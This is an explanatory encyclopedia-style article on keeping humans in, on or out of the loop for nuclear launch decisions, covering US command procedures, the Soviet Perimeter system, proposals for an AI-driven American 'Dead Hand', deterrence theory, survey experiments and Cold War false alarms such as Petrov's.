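# Human control of nuclear weapons: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

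## The nuclear decision chain and three ways to place a human in it

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not machines, decide whether a state uses its nuclear arsenal. The term also covers the procedures and devices that put this principle into practice. Machines have supported the decision since the early Cold War. Radars and satellites detect missiles, computers sort the sensor data, and radio networks carry orders to crews. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping AI subordinate to people (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, nuclear-armed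 states share a broad but loose consensus on keeping a “human in the loop” but have not agreed on what that involves.

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action once someone has switched the system on. Each term describes control over a single action, but a nuclear launch comes at the end of a long series of actions.

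### From a sensor signal to a launch

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that inform nuclear decisions and carry them out. US doctrine distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control, which is the president's authority over the weapons. Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone, and many more ordinary military sensors and networks that feed into them or could.

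The nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. US officials call reliability on demand “positive control” and protection against unauthorized use “negative control”, and the two requirements together are known as the always/never rule. They conflict because every lock, code and second signature that prevents an unauthorized launch can also fail or cause delay when a real order comes. Hays describes the US system of the late 1950s as a balance between “fail-safe” mechanisms, which prevent accidental or unauthorized use, and “fail-deadly” ones, which guarantee retaliation even after an attack has hit the national leadership.

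Infrared sensors on US satellites are likely to give the first sign of a missile attack by detecting heat, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. US practice requires warning data from at least two independent kinds of sensor, because a fault or atmospheric effect that causes a false infrared reading is unlikely to cause a false radar reading at the same moment. Analysts call this dual phenomenology. It does not protect against every kind of error. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of Soviet attacks, and both times US nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert.

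In the United States, the job of judging what the data mean then falls to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. During the Cold War, planners kept NORAD separate from the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the retaliation. Strategic Command has since taken over that role. Hays credits the separation with easing the pressure for a hasty launch.

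If the warning looks serious, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. A threat assessment conference examines the early data. A missile attack conference confirms the launch details and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. Together, the calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Each call follows a script. The 1979 false alarm got only as far as a threat assessment conference.

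Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. A military aide always stays close by with the “football”, a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president chooses from a library of prepared strikes or from options that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. The president then uses codes on a card called the “biscuit” to prove their identity. Advisers can argue for or against a strike, but the president doesn't need their agreement.

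The command center turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and transmits it over several routes at once. Submerged submarines receive it at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it and act on it independently, and no one person knows enough to complete the arming. Most US weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that blocks arming without the right code. All this takes time, and Hays points out that the designers of the locks intended the delay. After execution, commanders can still recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

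How long the chain can take depends partly on strategy. *Launch on warning* means launching in response to a detected attack before the incoming warheads arrive, which leaves leaders minutes. A *second strike* is retaliation by forces that have survived a nuclear attack. A leader who trusts those forces can wait to find out what has happened before deciding. Missile submarines are the main second-strike force because an attacker cannot easily find them. Shanahan worries, among other things, that AI might one day make them easier to find, which would give leaders a reason to act sooner. According to Hays, US plans contain elements of launching on warning, waiting for the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and officials deliberately keep adversaries guessing about which course the country would take.

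Other states organize the chain differently. India and Pakistan have each given control of the arsenal to a standing command authority. In Britain, the prime minister writes “letters of last resort” to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if they lose all contact. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Shanahan adds that the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States, which makes it harder to say where the chain begins.

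### Definitions borrowed from other weapons

The usual reference point for in, on and out of the loop is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09. It is a policy on weapons in general, and it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or use the word “loop”.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is supposed to attack only “individual targets or specific target groups” that a human operator has chosen. An autonomous weapon “can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator”. A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can “intervene and terminate engagements” before the damage becomes unacceptable. The popular labels come from outside the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members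 of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, supervised ones to a human on the loop, and full autonomy to a human out of the loop.

The department counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they too can fire without further human input. The main boundary in this scheme is therefore between weapons that wait for a person before firing and weapons that don't, whether or not a person can stop them.

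The in-the-loop category is also broader than it sounds. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets, points them out to the operator and decides when to fire, as long as a person selects the target. By the same test, software in a nuclear system could detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, provided that the president chose among them.

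The 2012 policy let supervised autonomous weapons defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, though the weapons could not select humans as targets. Most other uses of autonomous weapons needed the approval of three senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that have called this demanding review a ban. The reasoning behind the exception for fast attacks does not transfer well to nuclear launch, because a mistaken launch would do far more harm than an interceptor fired at a false target, which is wasted or at worst hits the wrong aircraft.

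The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the three categories with small changes. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that “human operator” had become “operator”, although the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The revision also makes clear that a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, is not a “specific target group”, and it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A warning satellite or a message relay selects no targets, so it would seem to fall outside the document's scope, although Hays mentions that the Air Force has formally designated NC3 as a weapon system.

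Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that this standard has no agreed definition either, and US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Tan's larger complaint is that the definitions apply to the weapon, while AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone fires it. This is a serious gap for nuclear forces, because most of the decision chain comes before a weapon is fired. The wording may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

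### Which loop?

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop can depend on where one draws the loop. The training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, produced in collaboration with Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up a target and works out how to intercept it. A human is in the loop at release but not during the flight, and no further fact about the missile would settle which description of the weapon is correct.

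A nuclear system has many decision points, and the human role can differ at each. Suppose a system uses software at three of them. At the warning stage, the software classifies infrared signals and sends an alert up the chain unless an analyst cancels it, so the analyst is on the loop. At the launch stage, nothing reaches the crews until the president has authenticated an order, so the president is in the loop. Once the order exists, network software chooses which satellite or radio path will carry it, and nobody reviews the choice, so people are out of the loop.

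A government could truthfully say that this system has a human in the loop, even though a machine controls which alarms the president hears about.

Official texts differ on which steps require a human. In 2022 the US promised to keep a human in the loop for “all actions critical to informing and executing” the president's decisions. This covers steps before the launch but leaves open which actions are critical. A draft that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 is narrower. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports, it would bar AI from any “decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon”, but does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that one senator had proposed a few days earlier.

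So the labels have a fairly definite meaning only when they are attached to a named function, as in “a human in the loop for authenticating the launch order.” “A human in the loop for nuclear weapons” is too broad to mean much. Even for a single function, the label may not hold for a whole crisis, since, as the British card notes, the amount of human involvement can change during an operation.

### One false alarm and a silent human

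A simple way to tell the arrangements apart for any single function is to ask what the system does if the human does nothing. This is its *default action*.

Suppose a nuclear state's warning computers report a massed missile attack, as American ones did in 1979, but no missiles are in flight. The computers feed a system that can send a launch order, and one officer is in charge of that system. The officer does not respond. Perhaps the line has dropped, or the officer cannot understand the display or has frozen.

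If the officer is in the loop, the system prepares the order and waits for the officer's approval. The officer doesn't give it, so no order goes out. The predicted time of impact passes without an explosion, which shows that the alarm was false.

If the officer is on the loop, the same alarm starts a countdown called the veto window, during which a supervising human can stop an automated action. If nobody stops it before the window closes, the order goes out and the state starts a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

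If the officer is out of the loop, the order goes out as soon as the data meet the conditions in the program, whether or not the officer objects. The last human decision was to switch the system on, which someone may have done weeks before.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens when the officer doesn't respond. Let *s* be the probability that the officer fails to respond in time, and *e* the probability that an officer who does respond makes the wrong choice. The calculation assumes that the system treats every warning as genuine. It also counts a failure to retaliate after a real attack as an error, as a deterrence planner would, though many people would not.

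| Arrangement | Chance of launch after a false alarm | Chance of no launch after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | (1 − *s*)*e* | *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* |
| Human on the loop | *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* | (1 − *s*)*e* |
| Human out of the loop | 1 | 0 |

If *s* is 10 percent and *e* is 5 percent, figures chosen only for illustration, a false alarm leads to a launch 4.5 percent of the time with the officer in the loop and 14.5 percent of the time with the officer on the loop. The difference is exactly *s*, because an officer who responds has the same influence in both arrangements and only the effect of silence changes. After a real attack, the chance of failing to launch is 14.5 percent with the officer in the loop and 4.5 percent with the officer on the loop. Putting a human in the loop therefore serves the “never” half of the always/never rule, and putting a human on the loop serves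 the “always” half.

The sum may make supervision look better than it is, because it assumes that people are as good at vetoing as at approving. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence without enough checking, gives some reason to doubt that.

An operator may be silent because communications have failed, so designers also have to choose a default for that case. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not start selecting new targets by themselves if the link to the operator fails. Britain's letters of last resort deal with the same problem by leaving a person, the submarine captain, to carry out a decision that another person made in advance.

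The two errors in the table also differ in severity. A state with a secure second strike can miss the chance to launch on warning and still retaliate an hour or a day later, but nobody can recall a missile launched on a false alarm. This is a strong argument for making inaction the default. It assumes, however, that somebody with the authority to order retaliation would survive the first attack, along with a working communications link to the forces. Late in the Cold War, Soviet planners were not confident that anybody with that authority would survive.

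## Automatic retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and the arguments for copying it

Perimeter was a Soviet military backup command system that could send a launch order to the country's missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. Some who knew of it called it *Mertvaya Ruka*, or Dead Hand. Development began in 1974, and the system entered service in January 1985.

American planners had the same problem. Blair (2014) describes declassified US studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents dealt with this by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, an arrangement known as pre-delegation. Soviet leaders would not do the same because it went against their political culture of control from the top, so they dug deep command bunkers and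 built Perimeter instead.

### From activation to launch

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would activate the system in a crisis by sending a “fail deadly” message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The General Staff normally withheld those codes so that lower ranks could not launch by themselves. With them, the bunker could issue a valid launch order.

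Once active, Perimeter monitored a network of sensors for the shock waves, radiation and jumps in air pressure that nuclear explosions cause. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the system's logic, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped to build it. If the sensors indicated a nuclear strike on Soviet soil, the system would check whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If any did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, Perimeter would shut down, because somebody was presumably alive to order retaliation. If the links were dead, it would immediately transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.

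The order then had to reach the missiles even if the country's cables and transmitters had been destroyed. A buried low-frequency antenna would send it to command rockets at launch sites up to 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order directly to the missiles below. Local crews would not have to do anything, even for the mobile missiles on trucks.

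Soviet forces rehearsed the sequence on November 13, 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

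### Did the officers in the bunker have a choice?

Accounts differ on the last step before launch. In 1993 Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out “certain mechanical procedures”, and that everything else was automatic. On this account, humans were out of the loop after activation, because the team had tasks to perform but no decision to make. It is less clear whether the team could have prevented a launch by not performing its tasks. A *New York Times* report, carried by the Roanoke Times (1993), quoted American intelligence analysts who thought such a system unlikely but possible. Blair's wording later varied. Ron Rosenbaum quoted him in Slate in 2007 as calling the retaliation “semi-automatic”, while the 2014 article again describes an apparatus that “automated retaliation”.

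In Yarynich's account, Perimeter kept a human in the loop. The system determined who held launch authority, but a launch still required an officer in the bunker to use that authority. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says the Soviets also drew up a fully automatic version but concluded that it was crazy. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says that Perimeter required, and still requires, a further human action before any missile can fire.

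Former Soviet officials gave American interviewers contradictory accounts in the early 1990s of whether the system was fully automatic. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically if sensors registered light, radioactivity and excess pressure. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, also said the military had rejected it, and that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had made the decision on Korobushin's advice.

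The most likely explanation is that engineers designed a fully automatic version, the high command rejected it, and the version in service needed officers to complete the launch. This fits the accounts of Yarynich, Hoffman, Podvig and Katayev, and it would explain why some insiders described an automatic system that others said did not exist. The evidence is thin because it consists mostly of a few people's memories, and Russia has since changed the system. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in a 2018 interview that Perimeter had been modernized (translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*). It is not publicly known whether the modernized system still needs officers to complete the launch.

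If the officers did have a choice, an officer could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. But the officer would have had to decide after losing contact with every superior, with sensors indicating nuclear explosions and a checklist to follow. When Thompson asked what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, “I cannot say if I would push the button.”

No single label describes the whole of Perimeter, because the leaders and the officers in the bunker had different kinds of control. After a detected explosion, launch authority passed to the bunker unless the leaders stayed in contact. The leaders were therefore on the loop for the transfer of authority, while the officers were in the loop for the launch.

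### A machine that lets leaders wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. If Soviet radars reported incoming missiles, the leader might not know whether to believe them. Without a backup, he might die before giving the order if he waited, so he was under pressure to launch on warning. With Perimeter, he could turn the system on and wait, because a real attack would bring retaliation even if he had been killed, while a false warning would lead to no explosions and therefore no launch.

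This is a serious argument, and it depends on two features of the design. Perimeter required actual nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar track, and a loss of contact with the leadership. The system may have made it easier to wait, but it didn't commit anyone to doing so. According to Blair, the Soviet Union also followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which he calls “accident-prone”.

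Pre-delegation meets the same need by giving commanders the authority to retaliate in advance. Blair notes that the conditions under which American commanders could order retaliation resembled Perimeter's triggers: lost contact with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Officers with such authority might use it when they shouldn't. Perimeter limited that danger by withholding the authority until sensors detected signs of nuclear detonations and the phone lines were dead, but this made it dependent on the sensors and the lines.

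### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two US deterrence specialists, made the best-known proposal for an American equivalent in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argue that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. A Soviet bomber took hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, and radar might not detect stealthy cruise missiles in time. They reason that deterrence would fail if an adversary came to believe it could strike before the president had responded.

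They consider three other responses to the shrinking time for decisions. The United States could build forces that are more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that those adversaries had equally little time to decide and a reason to negotiate. The fourth option is a command system that uses AI to detect an attack, choose among responses that the president has approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They admit that AI is “no panacea” and say their main concern is that the country stop ignoring the problem, whichever option it picks.

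Perimeter passed on authority after an attack had landed. Their system would go further by assessing the incoming attack and selecting the response itself.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) restates the proposal more specifically. Soon after an election, the president and advisers would consider a range of possible attacks, and the president would choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the processing of warning data and, once an attack was under way, show the president the previously chosen response that fit it best. In automatic mode, the system would select that response and authorize it. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a human would become involved if they disagreed.

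They say this design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already made the decisions. That is true in manual mode, where the president is in the loop. In automatic mode, software decides whether an attack is happening and which of the president's choices applies to it, the two judgments a president would most want to make at the time. They describe no period in which the president could veto a launch, so a president who could not switch the system back to manual mode in time would be out of the loop.

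The comparison with Perimeter also fails here. They write that an American dead hand “would serve a similar purpose” and mention that Perimeter may have allowed Soviet leaders to ride out a first strike. But their automatic mode responds to weapons in flight, before any have exploded, which makes it launch on warning without the president. Because it doesn't wait for an explosion, it lacks the feature that made Yarynich's argument plausible, and a false alarm that would not have triggered Perimeter could trigger it.

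### Replies to the proposal

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon covered the proposal under a headline saying that US experts wanted AI to control nuclear weapons (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*). The fullest published reply came a few weeks later from a weapons analyst. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, accepts that AI should sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base with a nuclear warhead store and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made such connections sooner would help leaders, but O'Brien objects to letting it command the weapons.

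O'Brien first disputes the claim that new Russian weapons leave the president too little time to respond. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long route, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can destroy a port, but it cannot reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, as they could during the Cold War. O'Brien argues that Russia built most of these weapons to get past American missile defenses, and that they have not changed the strategic balance. He is persuasive about the glide vehicle and the torpedo, but his argument is weaker for the cruise missiles, because a danger that dates from the Cold War may still be unsolved.

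More importantly, a surprise attack on Washington might kill the president, but it would not destroy the missile submarines at sea, which could retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first one, and perhaps the loss of the leadership and part of the arsenal. The objection about American deaths is weak because automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already on their way. Those Americans would die under either plan unless the threat had deterred the attack. The loss of the leadership is a better objection, because submarine crews need an order to launch.

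The United States could make retaliation more certain without automating the decision to launch. O'Brien suggests British-style letters of last resort, mobile command posts, backup communications, and restoring mid-air refueling to the next Air Force One so that the president could stay aloft longer. None of these is perfect, and if AI ever made submarines easy to find, as Shanahan fears, this argument would be much weaker. But they address the same weakness with far less risk than a machine that fires on warning.

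O'Brien also objects that the system's data would be unreliable. Adversaries would have strong reasons to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis, and fighting would then destroy many of the sensors and networks. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at champion level, but O'Brien replies that Go players always know where the pieces are. An automatic system with doubtful data might miss a real attack if it ignored the data, or start a war by mistake if it acted on them.

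One argument in the 2024 article holds up despite these objections. Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have less than ten minutes to make the decision for the first time. Working through the options in peacetime would surely help. But manual mode, or attending the exercises, would give the president the same practice while leaving the final decision open.

### Threats that nobody can take back

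Another argument for automation concerns credibility rather than speed. Retaliating after a nuclear attack cannot undo the damage and may bring more, so an adversary might doubt that a leader would do it. The doubt is much stronger for a threat to use nuclear weapons first against a state that can retaliate with its own. A threat might be more believable if the leader had given up the ability to back out.

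The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1960s. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one who moves closer to the edge raises the risk of a fall that kills both, and the other may give in. An automated launch system has elements of both examples, because it removes a leader's chance to change course and adds a risk of accident that might by itself frighten the other side.

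In 1960 Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a computer that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody could stop. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn was dramatizing the then-orthodox view that any nuclear war would be instant and total, a view he thought absurd.

One objection is that a commitment cannot influence an adversary who doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Rosenbaum makes this point in Slate by comparing Perimeter to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. The news still surprised former CIA director James Woolsey in 2009. “I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that,” he told Thompson, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still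 Ready for Action?*. The secrecy makes more sense if Yarynich was right that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, since it could do that without the United States knowing about it. Lowther and McGiffin say that after the United States found out about Perimeter, it signaled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership, which would mean that the system began to deter only after it was discovered.

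A state that announces such a system could be bluffing. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that outsiders have good reason for doubt, because no state is likely to show an enemy its launch software and leaders dislike giving up control. It argues that partial belief may be enough, given the stakes. That is plausible, but an adversary's reaction is hard to predict. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to the Dead Hand in an online post, and on August 1 Donald Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

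A human override makes the threat less believable because the leader can cancel the launch, but without one nobody can stop a launch that begins with a mistake. The commitment argument therefore favors taking the human out of the loop entirely, since each safeguard weakens the threat. If both sides follow Schelling's advice, neither can back down.

How much a state gains also depends on how believable its threat already was. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* from a first strike, expects retaliation to cost *C*, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. An attacker who simply weighs the expected results will hold back if

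*pC* > *G*

If retaliation would do an attacker a hundred times more harm than the attack would do it good, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent is enough to deter it, and raising that chance from 90 to 99 percent does not change its decision. Real leaders may not calculate like this, but the example shows why automation would add least to the threat of retaliating after a massive attack, which adversaries mostly believe already. Automation could add more to threats that are hard to believe, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest.

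### Testing the argument on voters and members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of that second kind in three experiments. Respondents read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second the AI system is on.

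The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use one by mistake. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| | Study 1 (September 2023) | Study 2 (February 2024) | Study 3 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 members of parliament |
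| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Support for crossing the red line | Significantly lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower, significant |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In Study 1, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. That study stated bluntly that “a computer—rather than Putin” would make the final decision. The later studies left this out because a real system might well have an override. With the softer wording, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer distinguishable from chance.

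Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to cross the red line but didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when the opponent was a computer nobody could bargain with, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right, and with so few respondents the result could also be due to chance. On the original seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 of a point.

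The 2025 version also reports on a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use in that case at 34.3 percent. Making the nuclear threat explicit raised their estimate by about 4 percentage points, and automating it added about half a point more. Compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control, automation had no significant effect on the public's hostility to Russia or support for military spending, although the paper had predicted that it would increase both.

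The researchers randomly assigned members of the public to one version of the survey and showed the MPs both versions in random order, so the difference in answers probably comes from the automation. But survey answers cannot show what a government would do in a real crisis, with allies to consult, classified intelligence and days of argument. The experiments also tell respondents as a fact that the system exists and is on. They therefore measure the value of an automated threat that the target already believes, although establishing that belief would be the hardest part.

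The experiments also do not test Perimeter or the American proposal. The imaginary Russian system defends a Russian invasion and fires in response to conventional weapons, whereas Perimeter was for retaliation after a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership. If the results apply to the real world, an aggressor has a reason to automate, but they provide little evidence on whether a state with submarines at sea would gain anything. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that states have less reason to fear losing their leaders, and a binding agreement against automated launch, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. They also want NATO governments to practice responding to an automated threat, because a state could announce such a system without having built it.

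## Why most experts reject launch without a human decision

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way for Soviet leaders to hold off on launching when a warning might be false. The best-known false warning of the Cold War came on September 26, 1983, sixteen months before Perimeter entered service. Opponents of automated launch often cite it because the officer on duty decided not to believe a computer's report of an American attack.

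### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new network of satellites. Soviet radars could give the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an attack, and the satellites might double that, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and the count soon rose to five. Petrov later said the computer gave the warning its highest confidence rating. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts the incident, including a siren and a red screen flashing “launch” and “missile strike”.

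Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had chosen orbits that viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the satellite on watch lined up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, producing flashes that looked like rocket exhaust. Forden and colleagues offer this as an informed guess. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that saw the same fields from a very different angle, which fits this explanation.

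Petrov drew on knowledge that the computer did not use. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite network was new and had flaws. He could not yet check his conclusion against radar, which would not have detected warheads until about halfway through their flight. He made his decision less than five minutes after the alarm, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50.

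It is much less certain that Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself, and the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Officers at command centers between his bunker and the General Staff could also have spotted the mistake. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) nevertheless credits him with preventing a war, and Messmer writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that he saved the world from “inadvertent nuclear escalation”.

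Specialists also disagree about how the Soviet leadership would have responded to the warning. Blair thought the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning. Others think that in 1983 it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory, and that a satellite alarm could at most have led to a preliminary order to prepare the forces. The evidence shows only that Petrov corrected a false report low in the chain during a very tense period. Nobody knows whether someone above him would have corrected it if he had not.

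He was also lucky that the missile count was low. If more clouds had reflected sunlight and the count had reached 500, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the attack was real. American officers had already seen a false alarm of a large attack.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) describes how it appeared at four command centers at once, in the pattern officers expected of a real attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board.

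According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the false warning came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers when it somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported instead that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still say so. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

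On June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command falsely showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The fault recurred on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

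US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms and traced their cause in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no screen showing what NORAD was sending.

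The officers in June 1980 had several clues that the attack warning was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. In the 1979 false alarm, the pattern was convincing and every post saw it, so the main evidence against an attack came from the sensors.

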